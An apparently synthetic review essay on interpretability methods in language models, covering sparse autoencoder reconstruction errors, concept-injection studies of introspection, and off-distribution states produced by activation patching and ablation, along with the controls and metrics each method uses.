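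The states of GPT-2 small have 768 entries, which leaves more room for such differences. If the model were equally sensitive to errors in a quarter of the dimensions and unaffected by errors in the rest, a uniformly random error would have about a quarter of its squared length in the sensitive dimensions. An SAE error of the same length with three quarters of its squared length there would do about three times the damage, which is within Gurnee's range.

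The states of first tokens are often more than ten times longer than those of other tokens. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that SAEs reconstruct these states with unusually small errors relative to their size. But at layers where the norms are large, replacing these states with their reconstructions damages the model's predictions more than replacing other tokens' states does. Gao and colleagues suggest that the directions that make these states long matter for predictions at other positions, which use the first token as an attention sink.

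### Plateaus around natural activations

The quadratic formula fails when a model corrects small errors. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated early-layer states of GPT-2 small in random directions without changing their length. When they started from a natural activation, the KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Turning a state that far by adding a perpendicular vector would require a vector 0.84 times as long as the state. They found no such plateau when they started from artificial states drawn from a normal distribution.

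If there is a plateau, the ratio between the effects of two equally long errors depends on their length. If both errors stay on the plateau, neither has much effect. If they are slightly longer, one may cross the edge while the other does not, because the edge is closer in some directions than in others.

Some of the flatness comes from using KL divergence as the measure. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, saw step-shaped KL curves even when they changed the state just before the output matrix, where no layers remained to correct the change. They therefore preferred to measure the distance between the altered and original states after the final layer, and this distance also showed plateaus.

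Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, traced the effect through GPT-2 Large by moving a state gradually from one prompt's activation to another's. For some pairs of prompts, the output hardly changed at first and then switched abruptly. Each additional layer made these flat regions, or plateaus, flatter and the switch sharper. Holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed had little effect. The plateaus also survived in a version of the model with its normalisation steps removed, so rescaling is not necessary to produce them. However, that version started as an ordinary GPT-2 Large, and a model that never had normalisation might behave differently.

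### Random errors with realistic correlations

Heimersheim and Mendel also compared pushes towards another natural activation with pushes towards an artificial state with the same mean and correlations as natural ones. Pushes towards the natural activation changed the output sooner. Heimersheim later added a note expressing less confidence in this result, because both kinds of push included a negative multiple of the original state.

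Lee and Heimersheim removed that component and repeated Gurnee's test with their two realistic controls: differences between correlated artificial states and differences between real states, both rescaled to the length of the SAE error. As Gurnee had found, uniformly random errors did much less damage than SAE errors. Either new control generally gave an average KL divergence closer to that of the SAE reconstructions than uniformly random errors did. At layer 6, SAE errors and correlated random errors had nearly the same effect for SAEs with a range of L0 values.

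The match varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why. Engels and colleagues later wrote that the effect "disappears" with the new baseline, which is fair for layer 6 but too strong for the model as a whole.

Gurnee's measurement was therefore correct, but "pathological" was the wrong word for the errors. They are still systematic. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, Engels and colleagues found that linear functions of the original activations explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE, and typically 70% to 95% of the variance in their squared lengths. They infer that an SAE largely fails to learn some sizeable regions of activation space. An error consisting of content the SAE missed would tend to lie along directions that natural activations use, so it should resemble a correlated random error more than a uniform one.

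### SAEs trained on the model's output

End-to-end SAEs behave differently because they are trained to minimise the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the original activation and with the reconstruction. An error therefore adds little to the loss if it barely changes those predictions. One variant also penalises errors in later layers, to discourage reconstructions that produce the same output through a different computation.

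Lee and Heimersheim extended the errors of each SAE at layer 6, without changing their direction, to lengths of up to about 100. For comparison, two natural activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average. For ordinary SAEs, the curve of KL divergence against error length stayed close to the curve for correlated random errors. For both kinds of end-to-end SAE, the KL divergence stayed low until a length of around 50 and then rose sharply. End-to-end SAE reconstructions can therefore be far from the original activations with little effect on the model's output.

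An error direction that has little effect on the model's output is weak evidence about the effects of the dictionary directions. Lee and Heimersheim perturbed internal states along dictionary directions and found that those from end-to-end SAEs affected the output no more than those from ordinary SAEs. At similar L0, directions from the basic end-to-end type had the weakest effect, possibly because they are spread more evenly through the space. All the SAE directions had more effect than uniformly random ones, but only some had more effect than correlated random ones. Directions from SAEs with lower L0 had stronger effects.

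### Moving towards a reconstruction

Giglemiani and colleagues tested whether moving an activation towards a reconstruction has the same effect as moving it towards a natural activation. They started from a natural layer-1 activation in GPT-2 small, moved it towards the target in 100 steps of length 0.5, and recorded the step at which the final-layer state changed fastest. They repeated the test with 100 equal steps that ended exactly at the target, to remove the effect of differences in distance.

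| Target | Mean step of fastest change | Length of push at that step | Share of the way to the target, in the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another natural activation | 41.1 | 20.6 | 52% |
| SAE reconstruction of that activation | 41.5 | 20.7 | 53% |
| Random state with natural correlations | 52.5 | 26.2 | 65% |

The reconstructions behaved almost exactly like the activations they replaced. But each push combined the SAE error with the difference between two unrelated natural activations, which were about 40 apart on average, and that difference made up most of the push. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the error than Lee and Heimersheim's test, which isolated the error. Every push also included the negative of the starting state, which may partly explain the gap between natural and random targets.

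Reconstructions also had plateaus around them, which artificial combinations of SAE directions largely lacked. Giglemiani and colleagues built these combinations by replacing each active direction in a natural activation with another. When the replacements were active about as often as the originals, the mean step was 49.6. Matching the angles between the directions as well lowered it to 43.5, close to the natural value, but the plateaus around these states were still no more pronounced than those around random ones.

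### Newer tests of the errors and the controls

SAE errors may be avoidable even when they do no more damage than realistic random errors. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B on squared error alone, then fine-tuned them briefly on a mixture of squared error and KL divergence. The fine-tuning used 25 million tokens, at most a tenth of a typical training run, and removed 20% to 50% of the extra loss. An extremely small correction to the SAE's weights gave more than half of the benefit, so much of the avoidable damage seems to have a simple, shared source. The fine-tuning gave mixed results on tests of how well the SAE's directions matched known concepts.

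Squared error can also make training focus on the wrong part of the activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) removes the single direction in which activations vary most, trains the SAE on what is left, and adds the removed component back afterwards. The SAE then reconstructs the remaining content more accurately. In GPT-2, about 84% of the reduction in error comes from ordinary tokens rather than the few with enormous activations.

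Correlated random vectors are imperfect substitutes for SAE directions, as they are for concept directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared single directions with blends in Gemma-2-9B. The mean exponent in their fit was 2.28 for SAE directions and 2.05 for averaged differences between random pairs of real activations. An exponent of 2 means the model treats single directions no differently from blends.

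Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, distinguished natural states from artificial ones with the same mean and correlations by measuring how much a layer lengthened them. Natural states usually grew moderately, while artificial ones often shrank. At the best layer, this test would rank a random natural state above a random artificial one 96.5% of the time in Qwen 3 8B, 98.3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 99.7% in OLMo 3 7B. Lee and Heimersheim added differences between artificial states to real activations, so their altered states may have been harder to tell from natural ones. Their other control used differences between real activations, which avoids artificial states, and gave similar results.

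KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of damage, because it increases with any departure from the original predictions, including improvements. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on whichever layer's state mattered most for predicting each token in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Its reconstructions had a KL divergence of 495, against 109 for a standard SAE (presumably totals over many tokens). Yet they lowered the loss by 0.20, while the standard SAE raised it by 0.10. Choosing the layer with the model's own top prediction instead of the true next token gave the same result, so the improvement did not depend on knowing the true token.

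Zeng and colleagues attribute the gain to the SAE discarding content that does not help the prediction. When they added the part of the error orthogonal to the prediction's gradient back into the state, the loss rose by 0.33. When they fine-tuned the SAE to match the original predictions, the KL divergence fell to 98 and the improvement disappeared. The model is tuned for conversation, so its predictions on web text probably had room to improve. Gurnee's result does not have this ambiguity, because the reconstructions raised both the loss and the KL divergence.

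## Concept injection and claims of introspection

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced concept injection in 2025 in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Researchers using this method inject a vector into a model and then ask the model about the injection. A model that reports an injected concept may be responding to what the vector represents, or only to the size of the disturbance. If it is responding only to the size, any vector of the same length should produce the same report.

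### The experiment

Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In some trials, Lindsey added a concept's steering vector to the residual stream from just before the question until the end of the answer. Lindsey computed one vector by subtracting a model's activations on a control prompt from its activations on a prompt in capital letters. When this vector was added, Claude Opus 4.1 said it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought related to loudness or shouting.

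Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the nine production models in the study. They reported and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected it at a suitable strength and layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one, though their actual rate of false positives could still be as high as about 3%.

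A steered model tends to write about the injected concept and could infer the injection from its own text, so it matters whether the model reports the injection first. In the successful trials, it did so before writing anything about the concept. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and draws no conclusion about subjective experience.

Later studies measure detection and identification separately. The detection rate is the share of injected trials in which the model reports an injection. It means little unless it exceeds the share of trials without an injection in which the model also reports one. The identification rate is the share of injected trials in which the model both reports an injection and names the right concept.

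Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, measured both with 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. Injection at layer 37 with a strength of 4 gave the highest rate of detection with correct naming. At that setting, the average detection rate was 38.2%, but 55 concepts had rates of at least 90% and 63 had a rate of zero. At strength 2, the average rate was 10.8%.

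These strengths multiply the raw difference between activations, so they are not relative strengths. The concept vectors in Gemma had an average norm of 4,664, so a strength of 4 added a vector with a norm of about 18,700. By contrast, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that detection rates in Llama 3.1 405B were below 25% for strengths of 3 to 6, even at the best layer. Rates were higher at strengths of 7 to 10, and at 11 the model's answers became almost entirely incoherent.

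### Disturbance as a rival explanation

An injected vector could make the model produce a report without using any information about the concept. It might push the answer towards "yes" whatever the question, or later layers might respond the same way to any unusual state, regardless of its direction.

The results on simple factual questions do not fit the idea that injection makes models more likely to say "yes" in general. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B 20 questions whose correct answer was "no", such as whether Australia is larger than Asia. For most of them, injection produced almost no "yes" answers. Among the exceptions, Qwen answered "yes" in 22.7% of injected trials when asked whether it had a special interest in fruits.

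Qwen gave more false "yes" answers when the questions resembled the original prompt. Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen that they could give it the feeling of having hands, then injected a concept vector and asked whether it had hands it could feel. At layer 30 and strength 6, it answered "yes" 29% of the time. At the same setting, it agreed in 16.3% of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen reported an injected thought more often than it gave either of these answers, but some of those reports probably come from the same tendency to agree.

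At many layers, a steered model was also about as likely to report an injection in *another* model, about which it had no evidence, as in itself. At other layers it was less likely to do so, which Lederman and Mahowald had once taken as evidence that the model had direct access to its own states. They lost confidence in this interpretation after finding that longer prompts about the model itself lowered the rate of reports in the same way.

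The disturbance also does not change the answer in every model. Macar and colleagues tested the base version of Gemma 3 27B, which has not been trained to act as an assistant. It reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and in 39.5% to 41.7% of trials with one at strengths up to 4. Injection at these strengths therefore did not make such reports more frequent.

### Random vectors of the same length

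Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested length directly in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept vector while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking about the injection. Attention could still carry information from the altered states to later tokens, but the text was identical with and without the injection. They measured the probability that the model's next word would be "yes" rather than letting it write an answer.

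The effect of injection depended strongly on the prompt. When the prompt included a text explaining how a model could have access to its earlier states, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. Without that text, the probability rose from 0.2% to 0.3%.

As a control, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replaced each concept vector with a random direction, rescaled to the concept vector's norm at every layer. They kept the layers, strength and prompts the same. Averaged over 16 prompts, nine concepts and ten versions of each vector, the random directions raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 points for the concept vectors.

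The exception was a prompt that asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient and included a poetic text about attention. On that prompt, noise raised the probability of "yes" by 10.9 points and concepts raised it by 45.1. Noise had an average effect of 0.24 points across all 16 prompts, so the other 15 must have averaged about −0.5. The near-zero average therefore partly reflects shifts in opposite directions cancelling out.

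Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used a task in which a general bias towards answering "yes" could not help. They listed ten tokens, injected a concept into the state of one or none of them, and asked the model to give that token's label or answer "none". Guessing a position every time would be right in only 10% of injected trials. The length of the added vector was a fixed multiple of the length of the token's own state, so the strengths in the table are relative.

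| Model | Layer | Relative strength | Right position, concept vector | Right position, random vector | Any position, random vector | Any position, no injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 3 | 48.34% | 0.84% | 3.37% | 3.33% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0 | 6 | 71.63% | 6.71% | 24.90% | 30.00% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0 | 5 | 84.16% | 0.00% | 4.59% | 6.67% |

Injecting random vectors did not make the models name a position more often than they did with no injection. Zou and colleagues ran 180,000 trials with random vectors per model, using 600 directions, so an unlucky choice of directions probably doesn't explain the result.

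The models' answers did depend on where the random vectors were injected, however, even though the vectors did not make the models report an injection. Zou and colleagues injected each vector at all ten positions, so reports unaffected by the injection would name the right position a tenth of the time. In Qwen and LLaMA, about a quarter of the reported positions were right (0.84 out of 3.37, and 6.71 out of 24.90). In Gemma, practically none were, which suggests that the noise made the model less likely to name the altered token.

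The comparison also favours the concept vectors. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that gave these vectors the highest accuracy, then kept the 300 concepts that worked best from a large English vocabulary. They did not select the random directions. The gap in the table is therefore larger than it would be between a typical concept vector and a typical random one.

The rejected concepts are also evidence that direction mattered more than size here, even among concept vectors, because their vectors had the same relative strength and often failed. Zou and colleagues compared low-scoring and high-scoring concepts in the attention heads that influence whether the model reports any position. An attention head compares a query from one token with keys from others to determine how much information to take from each. The main change in the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for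 the high-scoring concepts, but the query picked it up 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly.

### What Gaussian noise can rule out

Norm-matched noise has the same length as a concept vector, but it may not have the same effect on later layers. The sparse autoencoder experiments showed that a uniformly random vector may affect a model much less than an equally long vector in a direction that natural activations use. The two noise tests are therefore good evidence that length alone does not produce reports of an injection in the models tested, but they do not show whether a meaningless vector would produce such reports if it changed the later computation as much as a concept vector does.

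This objection has less force against Zou and colleagues' test than it would at low strengths, because the test used relative strengths of 3 to 6. At those strengths, a vector at right angles to the state turns it by 72 to 81 degrees, and after rescaling, the old state's share of the next layer's input falls to between 0.32 and 0.16. For comparison, the flat region that Heimersheim and Mendel found around natural states in GPT-2 small ended at about 40 degrees. Random and concept vectors therefore overwrote most of what the model had computed about the token to a similar extent, yet random vectors produced no extra reports. But later attention heads may have responded much more strongly to the concept vectors than to the random ones.

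Both studies used Gaussian noise with no correlations between entries. A stricter control could use noise with the same correlations as natural activations, or differences between randomly chosen activations. It could also scale up the noise until it changed a later layer as much as the concept vector did. Shuffling the entries of a concept vector would preserve its length but destroy the correlations between entries, so the shuffled vector might have as little effect as Gaussian noise.

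Macar and colleagues came closer to a stricter test by recombining real concept vectors. They divided concepts into those with detection rates above and below 32%, and took the difference between the two groups' average vectors. They then split each concept's vector into a component along this difference and a remainder, and swapped one of these parts with the same part from a concept in the opposite group.

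| Vector | Detection rate, readily detected concepts | Detection rate, rarely detected concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.1% | 8.8% |
| Component along the direction swapped | 39.0% | 34.2% |
| Remainder swapped | 44.4% | 32.8% |

The hybrids in the last row kept only one component of the original concept, yet their detection rates were far from zero, so detection evidently does not require an intact concept vector. It also does not depend on a single direction, because swapping either component changed the rate considerably. Because these vectors came from concepts, they cannot show how a model would respond to noise with realistic correlations.

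Another test by Macar and colleagues partly supports the disturbance explanation. They took the difference between two concept vectors and injected it in both directions, giving two injected vectors with the same length and opposite meanings. Both directions led to detection for 23.3% of pairs of readily detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs of rarely detected concepts. Injection along some axes can therefore produce a report in either direction.

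Macar and colleagues also found a possible mechanism in the model's later MLPs, where some features promote the answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. A push in either direction along a concept vector reduces their activity. Returning fewer than 200 of these features to their no-injection values during injected runs lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%, so the injection's effect on them evidently contributes to detection. This looks like a response to unusual states, but one that depends heavily on direction.

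### Vector norm as a predictor

Vector norm explains little of the difference in detection rates between concepts. Macar and colleagues found a weak negative correlation (−0.151) between norm and detection rate. The correlation became +0.161 when they controlled for the component along the direction that separates the two groups.

This check covers only a narrow range of lengths. The standard deviation of the norms was 982, or 21% of the mean, whereas doubling the strength doubles every vector's length. Increasing the strength from 2 to 4 raised detection from 10.8% to about 38%. Length therefore matters for a vector in a suitable direction, but it does not explain why one concept works and another fails.

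### Detecting an injection without naming it

A model that responded only to a concept's meaning should usually name the concept when it reports an injection. Lederman and Mahowald found that large open models often did not. They tested 821 concepts and averaged the results over several injection strengths. In Qwen3-235B, detection peaked at 53.9% (layer 30), while correct identification did not exceed 13.9% at any layer. In Llama 3.1 405B, the corresponding peaks were 31.7% and 12.9%.

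The wrong answers had little to do with the injected concepts. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong identifications, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Other guesses tended to be common words for concrete, pleasant things. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that the model has information that something is unusual but not about what it is.

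The timing of the injection also affected detection and identification differently. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often for injections in the middle and later layers. When the injection continued, correct names also tended to appear later in the answer than wrong ones. Some correct identifications may therefore result from ordinary steering, in which the vector gradually makes the concept's name more likely.

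Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the vector before asking about the concept and still recovered some information about it. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and measured the probability of each number at two layers before the output. With the explanatory prompt, the probability of the right answer averaged about 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. Most of that average came from "programming" and "truth", which scored above 95% but also accounted for 75% of all predictions, while "bread" scored 0.2%.

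Shuffling the list rules out a simple tendency to produce the concept's name. But, as Lederman and Mahowald argue, the injected information may persist in the model's states without causing its report of an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They also note that Singh and colleagues found that models could not reliably distinguish altered activations from matched changes to the input text, which suggests that the models respond to anomalies in general.

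Detection can be content-agnostic even if most random vectors don't trigger it. A model may respond to vectors in many different directions and still have little usable information about which one it received. Training can improve both detection and identification. According to Macar and colleagues, *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2026) fine-tuned models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and name 71.2% of concepts they had not been trained on.

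### Leaving out incoherent answers

Strong injections often turn a model's answer into repetition or nonsense, and studies score such answers differently. Lederman and Mahowald exclude them from their detection rates because the model neither reports nor denies an injection. Macar and colleagues count them as failures to detect. This choice can change both the detection rate and which injection strength appears best.

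Suppose an experimenter runs 100 injected trials at each of three strengths, with these invented results:

| Strength | Coherent answers | Reports of an injection | Rate among coherent answers | Rate among all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 19 | 20% | 19% |
| Medium | 60 | 30 | 50% | 30% |
| High | 20 | 14 | 70% | 14% |

From medium to high strength, the report rate among coherent answers rises from 50% to 70%, but the number of reports falls by more than half. The report rate over all trials is the rate among coherent answers multiplied by the share of answers that are coherent. At high strength, that is 0.70 × 0.20, or 14%.

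The remaining answers may also be unrepresentative because they come disproportionately from concepts that disrupted the model less, which could be easier or harder to detect than the rest. If the 80 incoherent trials at high strength had produced clear answers, the detection rate could have been anywhere from 14% to 94%.

Lederman and Mahowald kept a strength only if at least 5% of answers were coherent at every layer. They ran one trial per concept at each combination of layer and strength, so 5% would leave about 41 answers out of 821. A detection rate of 50% among these would be about 20 reports, or 2.5% of all trials. Excluding incoherent answers is mainly a problem at late layers and high strengths. Qwen remained highly coherent at early and middle layers for low to moderate strengths, so the exclusion probably does not explain its peak at layer 30.

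Excluding nonsensical answers can also distort a comparison between concept vectors and random vectors of the same length. If concept vectors produce more nonsense, the exclusion removes more of their trials. Reporting the share of coherent answers beside the rate for each type of vector would show this imbalance.

Pearson-Vogel et al. and Zou et al. measure the next token's probabilities, so they do not have to exclude any trials. But Zou et al. take the highest-scoring answer among the ten labels and "none", even if the model would have written something else. A trial in which the model would have written nonsense can therefore count as a correct detection.

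## Activation patching and states the model never produces

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another, so every inserted value comes from a real run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. The experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the output of one component, such as an attention head, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that component's output with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

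Experimenters usually copy only part of a model's state, and the model may never produce that part together with the rest. Copied values are therefore not necessarily safer than a scaled-up concept vector.

### Copying part of a state

In a patch, the source run supplies the values and the target run receives them. To patch along one direction $v$ of length 1, the experimenter changes the target's state until its component along $v$ equals the source's:

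$$\hat{h} = h_{\text{trg}} + (v^{\top}h_{\text{src}} - v^{\top}h_{\text{trg}})\,v$$

Everything at right angles to $v$ stays as it was.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns which directions to copy. It multiplies both states by a learned invertible matrix $W$, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and converts the result back. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write this interchange as

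$$\hat{h} = W^{-1}\big((I-D)\,W h_{\text{trg}} + D\,W h_{\text{src}}\big)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to copy and zeros for the rest. If $W$ is a rotation and $D$ contains a single one, this is the same as patching along one direction.

To train $W$, the experimenter first proposes a simple algorithm, with named variables, that the model might use. For each pair of inputs, the algorithm gives the expected answer if one variable took its value from the source. Training then adjusts $W$, but not the model, to make that answer more likely. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new pairs on which the patched model gives the expected answer. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) explains that Boundless DAS also learns how many coordinates to swap, which experimenters otherwise have to search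 for by hand.

This training rewards the right output and nothing else, so $\hat{h}$ can end up far from any state the model produces.

Mean-difference patching uses no single source run. The experimenter adds the difference between two average states, as in steering with a coefficient of 1.

### What to insert when removing a component

Ablation replaces a component's output to find out what the model loses without that component. Zero ablation uses zeros as the replacement, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of texts, and resample ablation uses its output on another text.

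Suppose a component outputs a single number, 4 on half of all texts and 6 on the other half. Zero ablation replaces the output with 0, which is 4 away from the nearest value the component produces. Mean ablation replaces it with 5, which is 1 away, and resampling always inserts 4 or 6. If the outputs were −5 and 5 instead, zero and mean ablation would both insert 0, which the component never produces.

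This arithmetic fits the results in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025), which compared the damage from zero and mean ablation. The correlation between the two was 0.988 to 0.999 in five models whose average activations were close to zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages often differ from zero.

Zero ablation can do more than remove information, because a zero can be so unusual that it acts as a strong signal to later components (*Circuit Breaking*, 2023). Mean ablation did much more damage than zero ablation in the image classifiers of *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), perhaps because zero was a common value for their units. An average can also have too small a norm, or lie where the model naturally produces no states, such as the middle of a ring of natural states.

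*The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls resample ablation probably the most principled choice, because every inserted activation occurs naturally. Each activation does occur naturally on its own, but the model then adds it to a residual stream computed from a different text, and the sum may be a state the model never produces in normal use.

Mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen texts, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. If all the texts are English questions, for example, the component still passes on the information common to all of them. Zero ablation removes that too, so if it has a larger effect, the cause could be the additional information it removes or the unnatural value it inserts.

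### Two natural states can make an unnatural one

Grant and colleagues prove that copying coordinates between natural states can produce an unnatural state. Suppose states have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), whose distance from the centre is

$$\sqrt{1^2+1^2} \approx 1.41$$

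The patched state is therefore 41% farther from the origin than the edge of the disc, although each of its coordinates is within the normal range. Copying the second coordinate instead gives (0, 0), which is inside the disc. But if the natural states lay only on the circle at the disc's edge, (0, 0) would be off-distribution as well.

Norm matching would move (1, 1) back to the circle, at about (0.71, 0.71). This would partly undo the patch, because the copied first coordinate would shrink from 1 to about 0.71.

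In general, patching coordinates from one natural state into another always produces a natural state only if the natural states include every combination of values that the coordinates take separately. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. DAS swaps coordinates after a change of axes, so the same condition applies to the new coordinates. The condition usually fails when the coordinates are correlated.

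Grant and colleagues then looked for such departures, which they call divergence, in language models. They tested mean-difference patching and SAE reconstruction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Boundless DAS in a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama. They paired each altered state with the natural state it was meant to imitate, which was the original activation for an SAE reconstruction and, for DAS, a natural state in which the algorithm's variables had the intended values.

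Grant and colleagues mainly used the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. Because two samples of natural states never match exactly, their baseline was the distance between natural states and the natural states that the interventions were meant to imitate. All three methods produced states further from the natural sample than this baseline. They also calculated distances to the nearest natural states and to flat surfaces fitted through neighbouring ones. They stress that this departure does not make a method invalid.

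Checking cosine similarity and norm can miss such departures. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), altered states in Gemma 3 had cosines above 0.99 with the originals and norms 0.91 to 1.10 times as large. But 95% of pairs of natural states at the same positions had cosines of at least 0.997 with each other, so a cosine above 0.99 is weak evidence that an altered state is natural. The study's comparison between positions is better evidence against general disruption, because interventions one token later moved the states about as far but had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence.

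### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless if the later computation ignores it. The simplest case is a change $v$ for which the next weight matrix gives zero:

$$W(h+v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

The set of all such changes is the null space of $W$. A change can also have no effect on later computation for other reasons. In one of their examples, two coordinates vary together, but the network uses only the sign of the second. With invented numbers, the natural states might be (1, 1) and (3, 3). Copying the second coordinate from (1, 1) into (3, 3) gives (3, 1), a state the network never produces. The second coordinate is still positive, so the output does not change.

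Divergence is pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs do not use, or causes a change in behaviour that the experimenter does not notice. Grant and colleagues show the hidden pathway in a small network with four inputs and three hidden units:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
u_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)\\
u_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
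\end{aligned}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network assigns an input to class A if $u_1+u_2+u_3$ is positive and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to both B states.

| State | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
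| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after patching: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after patching: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, so an experimenter who looked only at the output would miss that the state (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) gets its score entirely from $u_3$, which is zero for every natural state.

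Grant and colleagues also move the patched state to the nearest point between the two natural A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The score falls to zero, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused the success. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the other patched state, which uses $u_1$ as a natural A state does, moves to the same point and its score also falls to zero. The network does not assign this point to class A, even though it is an average of natural A states.

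To show how a patch can change behaviour unnoticed, they add a class C and a context value $c$ that is independent of the patch. For the state (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), A and B both score 0.25, with ties going to A, and C scores $c-0.5$. The network therefore answers A when $c$ is at most 0.75 and C when it is higher. No natural state leads to C unless $c$ exceeds 1.25. An experimenter who tested the patch only at $c=0$ would think it worked, but at $c=1$ the network would give the wrong class.

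Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. The patch through $u_3$ supports the claim that adding this vector makes the network answer A, but not that natural A inputs get their answer the same way. Even a change in the null space of $W$ can mislead someone who wants to know what individual weights contribute, because it changes those contributions in ways that cancel in the output. An experimenter may also make such a change on purpose, to test whether the model ignores it.

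Grant and colleagues therefore ask experimenters to test their interventions in different contexts and report how far they move the model's states. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) follows this advice. It also treats its strongest interventions as off-distribution and interprets only the rank order of their effects, not their sizes.

Automating the judgement is harder. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags a patched state if its Mahalanobis distance, a distance from the natural average that accounts for correlations, exceeds 2. Under the published formula, an ordinary state with 4,096 entries would have a distance of about 64, so this threshold would flag nearly every state unless the software rescales the distance. The library then labels a flagged state pernicious if the patch has a large effect, but a patch that works through the natural pathway also has a large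 effect. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in language models to test such detectors against known answers.

### Training patches to stay near natural states

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce divergence by adding a penalty to DAS training, the counterfactual latent (CL) loss. For each patch, they collect natural states in which the algorithm's variables have the values that the patched state should encode. The average of these states, $h_{\text{CL}}$, serves as the target:

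$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\hat{h}-h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h},h_{\text{CL}})$$

The full training loss is the ordinary DAS loss plus $\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$. In the Boundless DAS experiment, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange accuracy, so the patch did not need some of the divergence to work.

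They also applied the penalty only to the directions that DAS copies, using an artificial dataset with ten classes, two meaningful coordinates and 16 noise coordinates. Training on the penalty alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.007 along the meaningful coordinates and 99.9% accuracy, compared with 0.032 and 99.7% for training on the output alone.

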